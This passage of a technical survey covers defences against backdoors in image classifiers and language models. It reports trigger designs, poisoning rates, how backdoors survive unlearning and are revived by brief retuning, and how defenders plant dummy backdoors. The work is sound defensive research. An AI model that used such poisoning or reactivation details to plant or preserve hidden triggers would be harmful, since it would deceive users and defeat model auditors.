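Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images are poisoned. If the first 25,000 suspected images include all of them, the poisoning ratio in that group is 20%, twice the original. The next model therefore learns the backdoor more strongly and gives a clearer split. In a test with the Blended attack, the process stabilised after about ten rounds. Other defences use gradient ascent to remove a backdoor, but this method uses it to remove the normal task. Without gradient ascent, the replacement model's ACC fell by 5 to 13 points in the CIFAR-10 tests.

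Against six attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, HARVEY's replacement models averaged an ACC of 93.56% and an ASR of 0.85%. Ordinary training on the poisoned data gave 93.73% and 99.99%. CBD, an earlier method that focuses on learning the clean samples, averaged 90.09% and 16.41%. On Tiny ImageNet, HARVEY reached an average ASR of 0.11% without lowering average ACC.

HARVEY can discard some clean data without lowering ACC much. For BadNets on the ResNet-18, it identified every poisoned image, but only 55.69% of the images it rejected were poisoned. It therefore also discarded about 4,000 of the 45,000 clean images, yet ACC fell by less than half a point.

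Missing poisoned images is more dangerous. For WaNet, HARVEY found 98.54% of the poisoned images, leaving about 73 in the new training set. That is nearly as many as Turner and colleagues used to plant a BadNets-style backdoor. The WaNet attack still failed, with an ASR of 1.22%, but the same number of missed images could matter more for a trigger that the model learns easily.

The main experiments poisoned 10% of the data for most attacks, which gives the first stage many examples to find. With only 75 poisoned images, even a perfect first split would leave the suspected half only 0.3% poisoned. The model might then learn ordinary features before the trigger. Some clean images are also easy to learn, so HARVEY relies on a difference in learning speed large enough to separate clean images from poisoned ones.

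*BURN* (2025) and *Mellivora Capensis* (2024) also start from poisoned data, but they identify triggered samples by their tendency to keep the same predicted label when the defender perturbs them. In *BURN*, perturbing a poisoned sample enough to change its prediction tends to return it to its true class, so the defender can correct its label as well as flag it. Both methods depend on the trigger being more robust than ordinary features, while HARVEY depends on the trigger being easier to learn.

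### Language models

Li and Kim (2026) propose a method for generative language models that they say requires neither prior knowledge of the trigger nor a clean reference model. They make several copies of the suspect model and plant a different known backdoor in each. They then compare these copies with counterparts trained without a backdoor and look for changes that recur across the planted backdoors. Finally, they disable the parts of the suspect model that best match this shared pattern and fine-tune it briefly to restore fluent output. Li and Kim report that the repaired models resist several kinds of attack and still generate text well.

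The approach resembles TBAR, but TBAR strengthens the attacker's own backdoor and so needs samples with the real trigger or a reconstruction of it. In Li and Kim's method, the defender chooses the planted triggers and can make samples with them freely. The defender still needs ordinary prompts and responses to train the copies and to fine-tune the repaired model. The method also assumes that the attacker's backdoor changes much the same parts of the network as the planted backdoors, which is less certain if the attack is unlike any of the planted ones.

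## Whether removal carries over to new inputs and unseen triggers

A repaired model can fail on an input unlike the reference data, even if the trigger is the one the defender removed. For example, a defender might remove the yellow-square backdoor using daylight photographs of stop signs, and an attacker might then stick the square on a sign at night. The model can also fail on a trigger that the defender never targeted. The attacker may have taught it that a blue triangle also means "speed limit". If the defender found only the square, the model may still respond to the triangle, even if it now ignores the square at night.

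### The same trigger in new inputs

Reference data from a single setting cannot show whether a model ignores the trigger in every setting. Let t be 1 if a stop sign carries the square and 0 if it does not, and let d be 1 in daylight and 0 at night. Suppose the backdoored model labels the sign "speed limit" whenever the score

s = −1 + 5t

is positive. A complete repair would give s = −1 for every stop sign. A repair that works only in daylight would give

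s = −1 + 5t(1 − d).

Both repaired models score −1 on every daytime stop sign, with or without the square, so they have the same ACC and ASR on the reference data. At night, the square raises the incomplete repair's score to 4 and the backdoor works again. A network may learn the complete repair because it is simpler, but nothing in the daytime data requires that. A trigger search could expose the difference between the two models if its size limit allowed darkening the image as well as adding a square.

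A direct test would remove a trigger using samples from one domain, language or task and then check whether the same trigger still works in another. Two image experiments come close. When Wei and colleagues repaired CIFAR-10 models with ImageNet photographs, the BadNets trigger stopped working on CIFAR-10 images. Abdelraheem and colleagues removed a known trigger from a CIFAR-100 model with a weight change estimated on ImageNet-1K. But in both cases, the test images came from the repaired model's own dataset. The greater risk in deployment is the reverse case, where the reference data are familiar to the model and the later inputs are not.

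### A BERT model poisoned in pre-training

Das, Chen and Bhuyan (*Unmasking Backdoors*, 2025) tested defences after a change of domain. They used BadPre, an attack that plants a backdoor in the language model BERT during pre-training, before a task is chosen. They continued BERT's pre-training on a fully poisoned text collection, then fine-tuned it for three epochs to classify SST-2 film reviews as positive or negative.

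The table gives the ASR on SST-2 after five defences. The last three columns show attacks in which the attacker had the SST-2 data, so the domain did not change. MEFT is a variant of fine-tuning, PURE prunes parts of the network before fine-tuning it, and ONION deletes words that look out of place.

| Defence | BadPre | BadNets | RIPPLES | LWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 99.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
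| MEFT | 95.4% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.9% |
| PURE | 76.0% | 29.2% | 14.9% | 44.4% |
| ONION | 20.8% | 14.2% | 12.2% | 15.3% |
| X-GRAAD | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Fine-tuning failed just as badly when the domain stayed the same, so the domain change does not explain its 99.1% ASR. PURE did worse against BadPre than against the other attacks, but the choice of trigger alone can make that much difference. In another of Das and colleagues' tests on SST-2, PURE left an ASR of 2.5% when the BadNets trigger was "the silver quill" and 85.0% when it was "a crimson echo".

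The researchers' own method, X-GRAAD, performed best, but it is not unlearning. It leaves the weights unchanged and screens each incoming text, so the backdoor stays in the model, as it does with InstantForget. X-GRAAD scores each word on how much attention it receives in the model and how strongly it affects the output, then multiplies the two scores. If the highest product in a text exceeds a threshold, X-GRAAD changes one or two characters of the corresponding word, so that "cf" might become "cxf" and no longer match the trigger. This edit suits the rare-word triggers used in most of the tests.

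The filter can also be sensitive to new inputs. Das and colleagues set BERT's threshold so that 5% of clean validation texts score above it. By their formulas, a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words) can score at most n(n − 1), which is 90 for 10 tokens and 9,900 for 100. Real texts score well below this limit, but a threshold chosen on short reviews could flag many more clean texts if users submit long ones.

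The experiment covers one model, one attack and one dataset, and BadPre is available only for BERT. The domain changed between the poisoning and the defence, but the defender's clean samples and the test reviews both came from SST-2. The result therefore mainly concerns reference data that differ from the attacker's data. Repairing the model on film reviews and then measuring the same triggers in restaurant reviews would test the transfer to new inputs.

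### Removing one trigger and measuring seven others

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) reported an early, discouraging result for unseen triggers, finding that backdoors in language models can survive standard safety training. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) cites that finding and examines a different kind of training, in which the defender knows one trigger and teaches the model to ignore it. The paper then measures whether other backdoors in the same model also stop working.

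They used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. Their eight backdoors form four pairs, and each pair has its own kind of behaviour.

| Pair | What the model does after the trigger | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| French, German | Continues in that language | "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" |
| Positive, negative | Describes a good or bad situation | "Veloria Ashenmere Nimbral" |
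| Bob, Alice | Writes "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE" | "Toska Meraki Tartle" |
| Upper, lower | Writes only in capitals or only in lower case | "Chai Noor Strudel" |

To plant the backdoors, Bouger and colleagues continued each model's pre-training for 50 steps on educational web text, with 1% of the samples poisoned for each backdoor. They then made eight copies of the model and removed a different backdoor from each. Removal took 20 steps on fresh text. In 1% of the samples, they inserted the trigger after 25 to 50 words and kept the original continuation, so the model learned to continue the text as if the trigger were not there. They trained a ninth copy, the control, on the same kind of text without triggers.

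In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German, upper-case or lower-case trigger also suppressed the French one. Removing the Bob trigger left the French one almost unchanged. The control run, 20 more steps of ordinary training, did not reduce the attack success rate of any backdoor, so forgetting from extra training does not explain the suppression. General ability did not suffer. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the backdoored model scored 62.6% and the repaired copies scored between 62.1% and 62.7%.

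Bob and Alice were the hardest to remove indirectly, with their ASR staying close to 100% on average after any backdoor from the other three pairs was removed. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general behaviour such as switching language. Removing one backdoor completely does not guarantee that the others are gone.

The Gaperon models are a harder test because their developers planted the French and German backdoors during the original pre-training, and Bouger and colleagues added the others later. In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing either language backdoor also removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both language backdoors, and removing a language backdoor weakened the lower-case one. Removing one backdoor can therefore weaken or remove others that someone else planted at a different stage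 of training.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the average ASR of the untargeted backdoors fell further when the defender trained with a larger share of samples containing the trigger or a higher learning rate. These changes might also do more damage to the model.

The researchers took the test texts from the same web collection as the removal texts, so a low ASR is weak evidence of how the triggers would behave in other kinds of text, such as chats or code. They also counted only the attacker's original behaviour, so they would have missed trigger shifting, where, for example, the French trigger no longer produces French but still disrupts the text in another way.

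### Cross Activation Shift Distance

Bouger and colleagues propose that removing one backdoor suppresses another if both removals change the model in similar ways. To measure the similarity, they introduce the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD).

The calculation starts with the activations of the model's components, which are its attention heads and the feed-forward blocks known as MLPs. For an input x, let h₀(x) be a component's activation in the backdoored model and h₁(x) its activation after further training. The shift is

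d(x) = δ(h₀(x), h₁(x)),

where δ measures how different the two activations are. The main analysis uses cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. Averaging d(x) over many inputs gives one number per component, and together these numbers form the shift profile of that training run. For two runs i and j with profiles d̄ᵢ and d̄ⱼ,

CASD = ‖d̄ᵢ − d̄ⱼ‖₁,

which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two profiles.

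Suppose a model has three components and the defender wants to know about the French backdoor. All the inputs contain the French trigger. Removing the French backdoor directly gives the profile (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), which serves as the reference. If removing the German backdoor gives (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the distance is

|0.5 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.1| + |0.4 − 0.3| = 0.2.

If removing the Bob backdoor gives (0.1, 0.5, 0.1), the distance is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.1. Removing the German backdoor gives a result much closer to the reference, so by this account it is more likely to suppress the French backdoor.

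Real profiles are much longer, since Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLPs. The removals that suppressed its French backdoor ended with a CASD below 300, an average difference of less than about 0.28 per component. The ASR stayed high until the distance fell below a critical value, then dropped sharply. Bouger and colleagues report rank correlations between CASD and the remaining ASR of 0.88 to 0.95 for the Llama and Qwen models and 0.72 for the larger Gaperon model. A rank correlation of 1 would mean a larger distance always went with a higher ASR. The choice of δ sometimes affects the correlation. Using Euclidean distance instead of cosine distance lowered it from 0.90 to 0.73 for Qwen3 8B.

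These correlations are weaker evidence for the explanation than they appear. The profiles come from inputs that contain the French trigger. If a removal stops the model from switching to French, the model's activations on those inputs must change, probably in much the same way as when the defender removes the French backdoor directly. A small CASD may therefore result from the backdoor's disappearance rather than cause it. The evidence would be stronger if a distance measured early in training, before the ASR started to fall, predicted which backdoors would later disappear.

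CASD also ignores the direction of a change. Suppose one training run moves a component's activation from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and another moves it from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The cosine distance is 1 in both cases, so the two runs look identical even though their new activations are opposites. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that two removals with similar profiles may produce different activations. More importantly for a defender, calculating the reference profile requires the backdoor's trigger, so CASD cannot show whether an unknown backdoor is gone.

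### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

Bouger and colleagues suggest, based on their results, that a defender could plant a backdoor with a known trigger and then remove it, in the hope that the removal also suppresses any backdoor the attacker left. Li and Kim's comparison of planted backdoors relies on a similar overlap between backdoors.

The main objection is that the researchers designed all the triggers themselves, and in the main experiments every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words in the middle of ordinary text. The model may have learned only to ignore strings of odd words, as Bouger and colleagues recognise. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the Bob and Alice triggers had the same form and kept working after the other removals, so the behaviour attached to the trigger must matter too.

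Bouger and colleagues ran one test with a different form of trigger, replacing the positive backdoor's three-word trigger with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, so some transfer between different forms of trigger is possible. The weak transfer from French to emoji is hard to interpret, because they say this pair showed less transfer than others even when both triggers were three words. Giving the German backdoor an emoji trigger would be more informative, since the German and French backdoors normally disappear together.

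*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested the proposal directly with more varied triggers. The attacker's backdoor makes a chat model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. Its trigger is a random string of letters, a Shakespearean writing style or a particular sentence structure. The defender uses 200 examples to plant a second backdoor with the same effect and the trigger word "BadMagic", then trains the model to refuse 200 harmful requests that contain this word.

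Before testing the defence, Iwahana and colleagues compared how different triggers change the model's activations. For a trigger t and a layer ℓ, they averaged

h_ℓ(x with t) − h_ℓ(x)

over 50 inputs x. Unlike a CASD profile, this average keeps the direction of the change. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, and 0.6 to 0.8 for a word and a writing style. Part of the similarity may come from the output, because both triggers make the model begin a harmful answer, and Iwahana and colleagues note this.

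They report that the defence substantially reduced the attack success rate of the unknown backdoors in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models and kept the models useful. This answers part of the objection to Bouger and colleagues' triggers, since a writing style has little in common with an inserted word. However, the defender must know what the attacker wants the model to do. This is consistent with Bouger and colleagues' results, where a language backdoor substituted well for another language backdoor but poorly for a fixed sentence.

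The removal stage also trains the model further to refuse harmful requests, and the ASR in this experiment is the share of triggered harmful requests that the model does not refuse. A model that became more likely to refuse any harmful request would have a low ASR even if the two backdoors had nothing in common. Running the refusal training without first planting a backdoor would show how much the planting contributes.

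In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) had already tried a version, Locphylax, that does not require the defender to know the attacker's aim. Locphylax plants two known triggers and adds a loss that pulls the model's final-layer activations for them together. It then trains the model to answer correctly when either trigger is present. The defender needs a clean part of the training data. In one case study, the attacker's trigger, "Current year: 2024", made the model start its answer with "Aha". The defender's triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", produced a different fixed phrase.

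Lin and colleagues explain the effect as overwriting. Strong training on the new triggers changes the model's response to the attacker's old one, which also starts to produce the defender's phrase. Correcting that phrase then corrects the response to all three triggers. The table gives the average ASR on SST-2 for three kinds of attacker's trigger: a word, a phrase and a longer text. Fine-Mixing is an earlier defence that combines the backdoored model's weights with those of a clean one.

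| Model | Before repair | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-Mixing | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 27.5% | 2.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 9.4% | 4.4% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 94% and 96%, so Locphylax did not achieve its low ASR by damaging the model. These are good results against triggers the defender did not know. But the attacker's triggers were again inserted text, and in the case study both sides used a fixed phrase as the output. Bouger and colleagues' experiments suggest that a fixed phrase would be harder to overwrite with a different kind of backdoor, such as one that switches language.

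A defender who plants a backdoor knows its trigger, so they can measure its ASR to check whether the backdoor is gone and keep training if it remains. But it is risky to treat this measurement as evidence about the attacker's backdoor. In Llama 3.1 8B, a defender who planted and removed the French backdoor could measure an ASR near zero on the French trigger while the attacker's Bob backdoor still worked almost every time.

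### Recognising new backdoors from simulated ones

*Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes ProtoPurify, a defence that builds a collection of known backdoors and uses it to repair many models. It does not plant anything in the suspect model. The defender needs the clean base model the attacker started from, and the collection works only for models with the same architecture.

The collection consists of pairs of models. The defender fine-tunes one copy of the base model on a poisoned dataset and another on the clean version of the same dataset, with the same settings. The difference between their weights,

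v = θ_backdoored − θ_clean,

is a backdoor vector. Subtracting the clean model's weights should remove the changes that come from learning the ordinary task. Averaging the vectors for one dataset over several attacks gives a prototype, which keeps what the attacks have in common.

Suppose a model has two weights, one for the ordinary task and one for the backdoor. Three attacks on the same dataset give the vectors (1, 2), (0, 2) and (−1, 2). Their average, the prototype, is (0, 2), which contains only the backdoor part. If fine-tuning has changed the suspect model's weights by (4, 2), the defender removes the part that matches the prototype, (0, 2), and keeps (4, 0).

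In a real model, the defender repairs each weight matrix separately:

1. Compute the suspect model's weight change from the base model, and choose the prototype with the highest cosine similarity to it.
2. Find the layer at which this similarity rises sharply, and leave the layers below it unchanged.
3. Split each remaining matrix of weight changes into simple components, using singular value decomposition.
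4. Shrink the components that align unusually well with the prototype, typically by 90% to 100%.

Subtracting the clean model is essential. Without it, the repaired models classified at most 24.4% of the clean texts correctly on Emotion, a dataset of short texts labelled by feeling, and the ASR on SST-2 stayed between 45.9% and 73.5%. The prototypes evidently contained so much of the ordinary task that removing them damaged the model or failed to eliminate the backdoor.

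Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPurify on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with five classification datasets and four attacks. They always excluded prototypes built from the dataset under test, so the repair had to carry over to a new dataset. In the detailed results, the attack success rate is below 10%, as the paper's summary reports, for only 16 of the 40 combinations of model, dataset and attack. Most of the other rates are between 10% and 20%, and the highest is 33.1%.

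Some of the remaining ASR is ordinary error. On SST-2, an ASR of 9.3% at an accuracy of 92.5% is close to the 7.5% error rate, so the trigger explains little of it. The 33.1% ASR comes from a model with an accuracy of 46.2% on a three-class task, where evenly spread errors would account for about 27%. An ASR of 22.0% on SST-2 at an accuracy of 92.9% is more worrying, because it is about three times the expected error rate. That result was for the VPI attack, which is triggered by a topic rather than a particular word.

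Leaving out the dataset is a weaker test than leaving out the attack. The collection appears to have included all four attacks, so the classification results are mainly evidence that a known kind of attack can be recognised on new data. Familiarity with the attack helps. With ten backdoor vectors each time, prototypes from the right attack gave a lower attack success rate (ASR) and higher clean accuracy than prototypes from a random selection. Vectors from the expected task also lowered the ASR, by 8.0 percentage points on Emotion and 3.4 on SST-2.

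The tests on generated text are better evidence on whether removal works on unseen backdoors. Chen and colleagues repaired chat models using prototypes from the classification tasks, and two of the three attacks, DTBA and AutoPoison, were not among the four in the classification tests. DTBA splits its trigger across several turns of a conversation. The table lists clean performance first, then ASR.

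| Attack | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after | Mistral 7B, before | Mistral 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTBA | 81.0% / 59.5% | 80.5% / 8.5% | 55.0% / 77.0% | 87.5% / 6.0% |
| AutoPoison | 99.9% / 80.0% | 95.5% / 6.5% | 99.9% / 82.7% | 96.0% / 8.0% |
| VPI | 97.5% / 99.0% | 94.5% / 8.0% | 99.0% / 100% | 95.0% / 9.0% |

The ASR fell below 10% in all six cases, and clean performance dropped by at most 4.4 points. A prototype from one task can therefore weaken backdoors in another, including some from attacks outside the classification tests. Transfer may be weaker on a model trained by someone else, because the prototypes and suspect models here came from the same base models and the same researchers trained both, which may have made their weight changes more alike.

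## Whether a backdoor is erased or only suppressed

The results for ProtoPurify, like almost all those reported so far, give the ASR only right after the repair. A low ASR at that point doesn't show whether the backdoor was erased or only suppressed. It is suppressed if the trigger no longer works but the model relearns the association quickly, and erased if relearning is no easier than in a model that never had the backdoor. The argument for trusting a repaired model requires erasure, because its last premise is that a low ASR means the association is gone.

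The earlier road-sign model with the score −1 + 5t, where t is 1 if a stop sign carries the square, shows why the ASR cannot separate the two. Suppose two weights in a row produce the 5. The weight b detects the square, the weight a passes the result on, and the score becomes

s = −1 + a · b · t.

A positive score again means "speed limit". The backdoored model has a = 1 and b = 5. Two repairs each set a to 0, but one leaves b at 5 and the other reduces it to 0.1, about what a clean network might have by chance. Both repaired models give every stop sign a score of −1, so no test on stop signs can distinguish them.

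Suppose we then train each model for one step, with step size 0.2, on a stop sign that has the square and the label "speed limit". In the first model, where the repair only disconnected the detector, a rises to 0.73 and the score for the triggered sign rises to 2.66, so the backdoor returns. In the second, where the repair removed the detector, a rises to only 0.015 and the score hardly changes.

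### The retuning test

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), a different group from the Min and colleagues who proposed ULRL, applied the same idea to real networks in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They trained each repaired CIFAR-10 model for five epochs, or passes through the data, on 1,000 images. All the images were clean except for the few that carried the trigger: five for BadNets, one for Blended, two for the label-consistent attack and ten for SSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image.

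They ran the same test on two controls, a model trained without poison and a backdoored model fine-tuned on images with the real trigger and the correct labels. A real defender could not do that fine-tuning. The table gives the ASR before and after retuning for a ResNet-18 with 5% of its training data poisoned.

| Model | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.57% / 0.20% | 0.90% / 8.12% | 0.61% / 1.26% | 0.81% / 1.33% |
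| Repaired with the real trigger | 0.94% / 1.08% | 3.37% / 4.93% | 0.53% / 2.47% | 0.52% / 0.41% |
| Wu and Wang's pruning | 4.24% / 100% | 0.30% / 54.93% | 0.44% / 82.74% | 0.92% / 97.92% |
| Feature shift tuning | 0.78% / 100% | 0.81% / 99.87% | 0.63% / 85.53% | 0.41% / 90.36% |
| I-BAU | 1.61% / 100% | 5.77% / 100% | 1.63% / 93.99% | 2.49% / 99.29% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.08% / 100% | 0.00% / 99.8% | 2.46% / 68.57% | 2.64% / 99.97% |

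Before retuning, the repaired models look as safe as the never-poisoned one, but afterwards most of the backdoors work almost as well as they did originally. Min and colleagues report that, averaged across their settings, the attack success rate recovered by about 82 points for Wu and Wang's pruning and 85 for feature shift tuning, while it stayed low for both controls.

The control with the real trigger shows that plain fine-tuning can erase a backdoor if the defender has triggered images with correct labels. BTI-DBF also trains on such images, but it has to reconstruct the trigger. The difference between 1.08% and 100% for BadNets suggests that a reconstructed trigger can be good enough to stop the real one from working but still miss part of what the model learned.

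The test means little without the never-poisoned model for comparison, because any network will learn a backdoor from enough triggered samples. Min and colleagues note that using ten BadNets images instead of five would have raised the clean model's ASR significantly, so they chose the number of triggered images separately for each attack. A curve showing the ASR for one, two, five, ten and more triggered images would be more informative than a single point, since it would show how many fewer samples the attacker needs because of the old backdoor.

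Some repairs held. With 1% of the training data poisoned, Wu and Wang's pruning left the Blended attack with an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.82% after retuning, below the clean model's 2.77%. With I-BAU on a ResNet-50, the ASR for BadNets rose to only 17.94%. Suppression is common, but whether it occurs depends on the attack and the network as well as the defence.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect for secrets that a language model has memorised. One edit stopped the model from producing a secret, but a single training step on that secret made the model produce it again. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025), which concerns models that should forget a whole class, warns that a failed relearning attack does not prove safety, because a different attack may still exploit what remains. An attacker may also be able to reactivate a suppressed backdoor without access to the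 weights, by querying the repaired model and adjusting the triggered inputs.

### The path between the backdoored and repaired weights

To explain the difference, Min and colleagues examined models that lie between the backdoored one and the repaired one. If W₀ are the backdoored weights and W₁ the repaired weights, they computed

W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

for values of t from 0 to 1 and measured the ASR of each mixture. The method comes from research on linear mode connectivity. Two networks are linearly connected if the error does not rise anywhere on the straight line between their weights.

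The ASR is near 100% at one end of this line and near zero at the other, so it must change somewhere. A steady change is therefore weak evidence for Min and colleagues' conclusion that the two models lie in separate low-loss regions. They also found almost no barrier on clean images. Where the ASR changes is more informative. With most defences, it was above 20% once the backdoored model supplied more than half the mixture, but with the model repaired on the real trigger, it stayed at 2% or below until the backdoored model supplied over 80%.

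In the two-weight example, the mixture of the backdoored model and the model with a = 0 and b = 5 has a = 1 − t and b = 5. The trigger works when the product of a and b exceeds 1, so it works for every t below 0.8. For the model with b = 0.1, it works only for t below about 0.56. The two repaired models give identical answers, but mixing each with the backdoored model shows that one of them still has the detector.

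By this account, ordinary repairs stop as soon as the attack success rate (ASR) is low. The weights are then still close to the backdoored model along this line, and a few steps of retuning return them to it. Repairs that use the real trigger move the weights further from the backdoored model.

Distance along the path does not necessarily mean that the association is completely gone, though. Training on triggered images with correct labels can also teach the model to discount the trigger, which a never-poisoned model had no reason to learn. After retuning, the models repaired with the real trigger averaged an ASR of 2.22% in the table above, slightly below the never-poisoned model's 2.73%. They meet the definition of erasure, but learned resistance to the trigger could explain their low ASR just as well as a missing association could.

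### Path-Aware Minimization

Min and colleagues turned the explanation into a defence, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM). The defender uses BTI-DBF to make images with a reconstructed trigger, gives them their correct labels and mixes them with the clean reference data. Each training step then has three parts:

1. Compute the direction from the current weights W back to the backdoored weights, d = W₀ − W.
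2. Take a temporary step of length ρ in that direction, to W + ρd/‖d‖, where the backdoor is stronger.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss there, and use it to update W.

Once the trigger stops working, ordinary training has few errors left to correct. PAM still has errors to correct because it moves back to weights where the trigger works and computes the gradient there. For example, suppose the defender trains the suppressed model, with a = 0 and b = 5, on a correctly labelled stop sign with the square. The ordinary gradient changes only a, because the gradient for b is proportional to a, which is zero. With ρ = 0.5, PAM computes the gradient at a = 0.5 and b = 5, where the model again outputs "speed limit". This makes the update to a about three times as large and also moves b slightly towards zero.

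On the ResNet-18 from the table, PAM's ASR after retuning was 3.90% for BadNets, 2.69% for Blended, 3.31% for SSBA and 8.31% for the label-consistent attack. ACC fell from 94.57% to 92.68% on average, about a point more than it did with the real trigger. The average ASR after retuning was 0.95% on CIFAR-100 and 7.48% on Tiny ImageNet, where ACC fell by almost five points.

The experiments also support the explanation itself. For the Blended attack, Min and colleagues varied only the length of the temporary step:

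| ρ | ACC after repair | ASR after repair | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.03% | 6.33% | 33.29% |
| 0.3 | 93.64% | 2.07% | 10.06% |
| 0.5 | 93.34% | 1.67% | 2.69% |
| 0.9 | 91.99% | 1.00% | 0.30% |

Raising ρ from 0.3 to 0.9 changes the ASR after repair by about one point but lowers the ASR after retuning by almost ten. FT-SAM steps towards higher loss in general instead of towards the backdoored model. When it was combined with BTI-DBF's reconstructed triggers, the ASR after retuning was at least 92% for all four attacks, so the direction of the step matters.

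Having to choose ρ is a practical weakness. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, Min and colleagues used 0.5 for two attacks and 0.9 for the other two, but a defender does not know the attack. Min and colleagues therefore suggest raising ρ as long as ACC stays above a chosen limit, such as 92%. This is workable if the reference data match the training data, because the defender can then measure ACC.

### Unlearning as deliberate forgetting

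A model that learns tasks in sequence often forgets the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to cause this forgetting on purpose. They describe the model's history as a clean task, then a backdoor task, then an unlearning task. The weights after each task are θ_c, θ_b and θ_u, respectively. Real poisoned training mixes the first two tasks, but in a BadNets test the model reached similar ACC and ASR whichever came first.

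They call unlearning complete if the final model gives the same outputs as the model with weights θ_c, on both clean and triggered inputs. To find out what this requires, they assume that a network's output changes linearly with its weights. With g(x) as the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, the remaining difference is

f(x; θ_u) − f(x; θ_c) = g(x) · [(θ_u − θ_b) + (θ_b − θ_c)].

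The first bracketed change is the repair, and the second planted the backdoor. On triggered inputs, the difference vanishes if the repair exactly reverses the backdoor's change, though only the part of that change that affects triggered inputs has to cancel. On clean inputs, planting the backdoor ideally changed nothing, so g(x) · (θ_b − θ_c) = 0, and the repair must also satisfy g(x) · (θ_u − θ_b) = 0. The repair should therefore run opposite to the backdoor's weight change and be orthogonal to g(x) on clean inputs. TBAR's subtraction follows the same logic.

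A model can also meet this definition of complete unlearning without its backdoor being erased. The model with a = 0 and b = 5 gives stop signs the same scores as the one with b = 0.1, but it relearns the backdoor in one step. This difference doesn't appear under the linear assumption, which keeps g(x) fixed, so two models with equal outputs learn equally fast. Retuning is still needed to check whether the backdoor was erased.

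### BI-BAU

The defender has neither θ_c nor the trigger, so Zhu and colleagues look for substitutes for triggered images. A good substitute makes the backdoored model answer with the target class, while a clean model would still give the correct label. Their method, Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (BI-BAU), uses the model under repair in place of the unknown clean model. It alternates between two steps:

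1. Change each reference image, within a limit, so that the frozen backdoored model gets it wrong but the current model still recognises its real content. An extra term steers the change in the image's features towards the direction in which the backdoored model's final layer differs from the current one.
2. Train the current model to give the changed images their correct labels, together with ordinary training on the clean images.

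The second step also adds two terms that control where the weights move. With d = θ_b − θ, they are

γ₁ / (1 + dᵀF_u d) + γ₂ dᵀF_c d.

The matrix F_u measures how strongly each weight affects the model's answers on the changed images, and F_c measures the same for the clean images. The first term falls as the weights move away from the backdoored model in directions that affect answers on the changed images. The second term rises if they move in directions that affect answers on the clean images.

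One version of BI-BAU requires the target class, and the other accepts any wrong prediction from the backdoored model. The next table gives results for the second version against ten attacks, two of them designed to evade defences. Before repair, the CIFAR-10 models averaged an ACC of 90.32% and an ASR of 97.00%.

| Method | CIFAR-10: ACC | CIFAR-10: ASR after repair | CIFAR-10: ASR after retuning | Tiny ImageNet: ASR after retuning |
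|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair with the real trigger | 87.35% | 0.44% | 10.04% | 4.24% |
| BI-BAU | 84.18% | 3.91% | 12.48% | 31.91% |
| PAM | 83.14% | 12.86% | 45.18% | 64.61% |
| Wu and Wang's pruning | 86.34% | 17.07% | 51.35% | 82.03% |
| SAU | 84.42% | 10.83% | 77.73% | 85.51% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude from the CIFAR-10 averages that BI-BAU comes close to unlearning with the true trigger, but these averages obscure a larger gap across eight of the ten attacks. On those eight, repair with the true trigger averages 0.4% after retuning, compared with 13.3% for BI-BAU. The true trigger's overall average of 10.04% comes almost entirely from the other two attacks, SSBA (26.10%) and Refool (70.80%), whose trigger looks like a reflection in glass. The high figure for Refool may mean that any model learns this trigger from two images. The result for a never-poisoned model would show whether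 this is the case.

On Tiny ImageNet, even the averages show the gap. BI-BAU's ASR after retuning was 96.72% for SIG and 66.68% for Narcissus, an attack that poisons very few images and leaves their labels correct. The version that is given the target class did better, with an average ASR of 13.53%, but its ACC fell by 14 points.

PAM's failures on CIFAR-10 were worst where the trigger shares many features with clean images. Its attack success rate (ASR) after retuning was 82.50% for Refool, 72.66% for Narcissus and 69.62% for SIG. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to BTI-DBF, whose reconstructions are poor when it cannot separate clean features from the backdoor's. That explanation does not fit BadNets, which uses a simple patch as its trigger, but PAM's ASR there was also high, at 58.10% compared with 3.90% in its own paper. The retuning may have been harsher than in the original test,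 because Zhu and colleagues report adding clean images equal to only 0.02% of the training set, compared with about 2% originally. Unless that figure is a misprint, the triggered images would have had far more weight.

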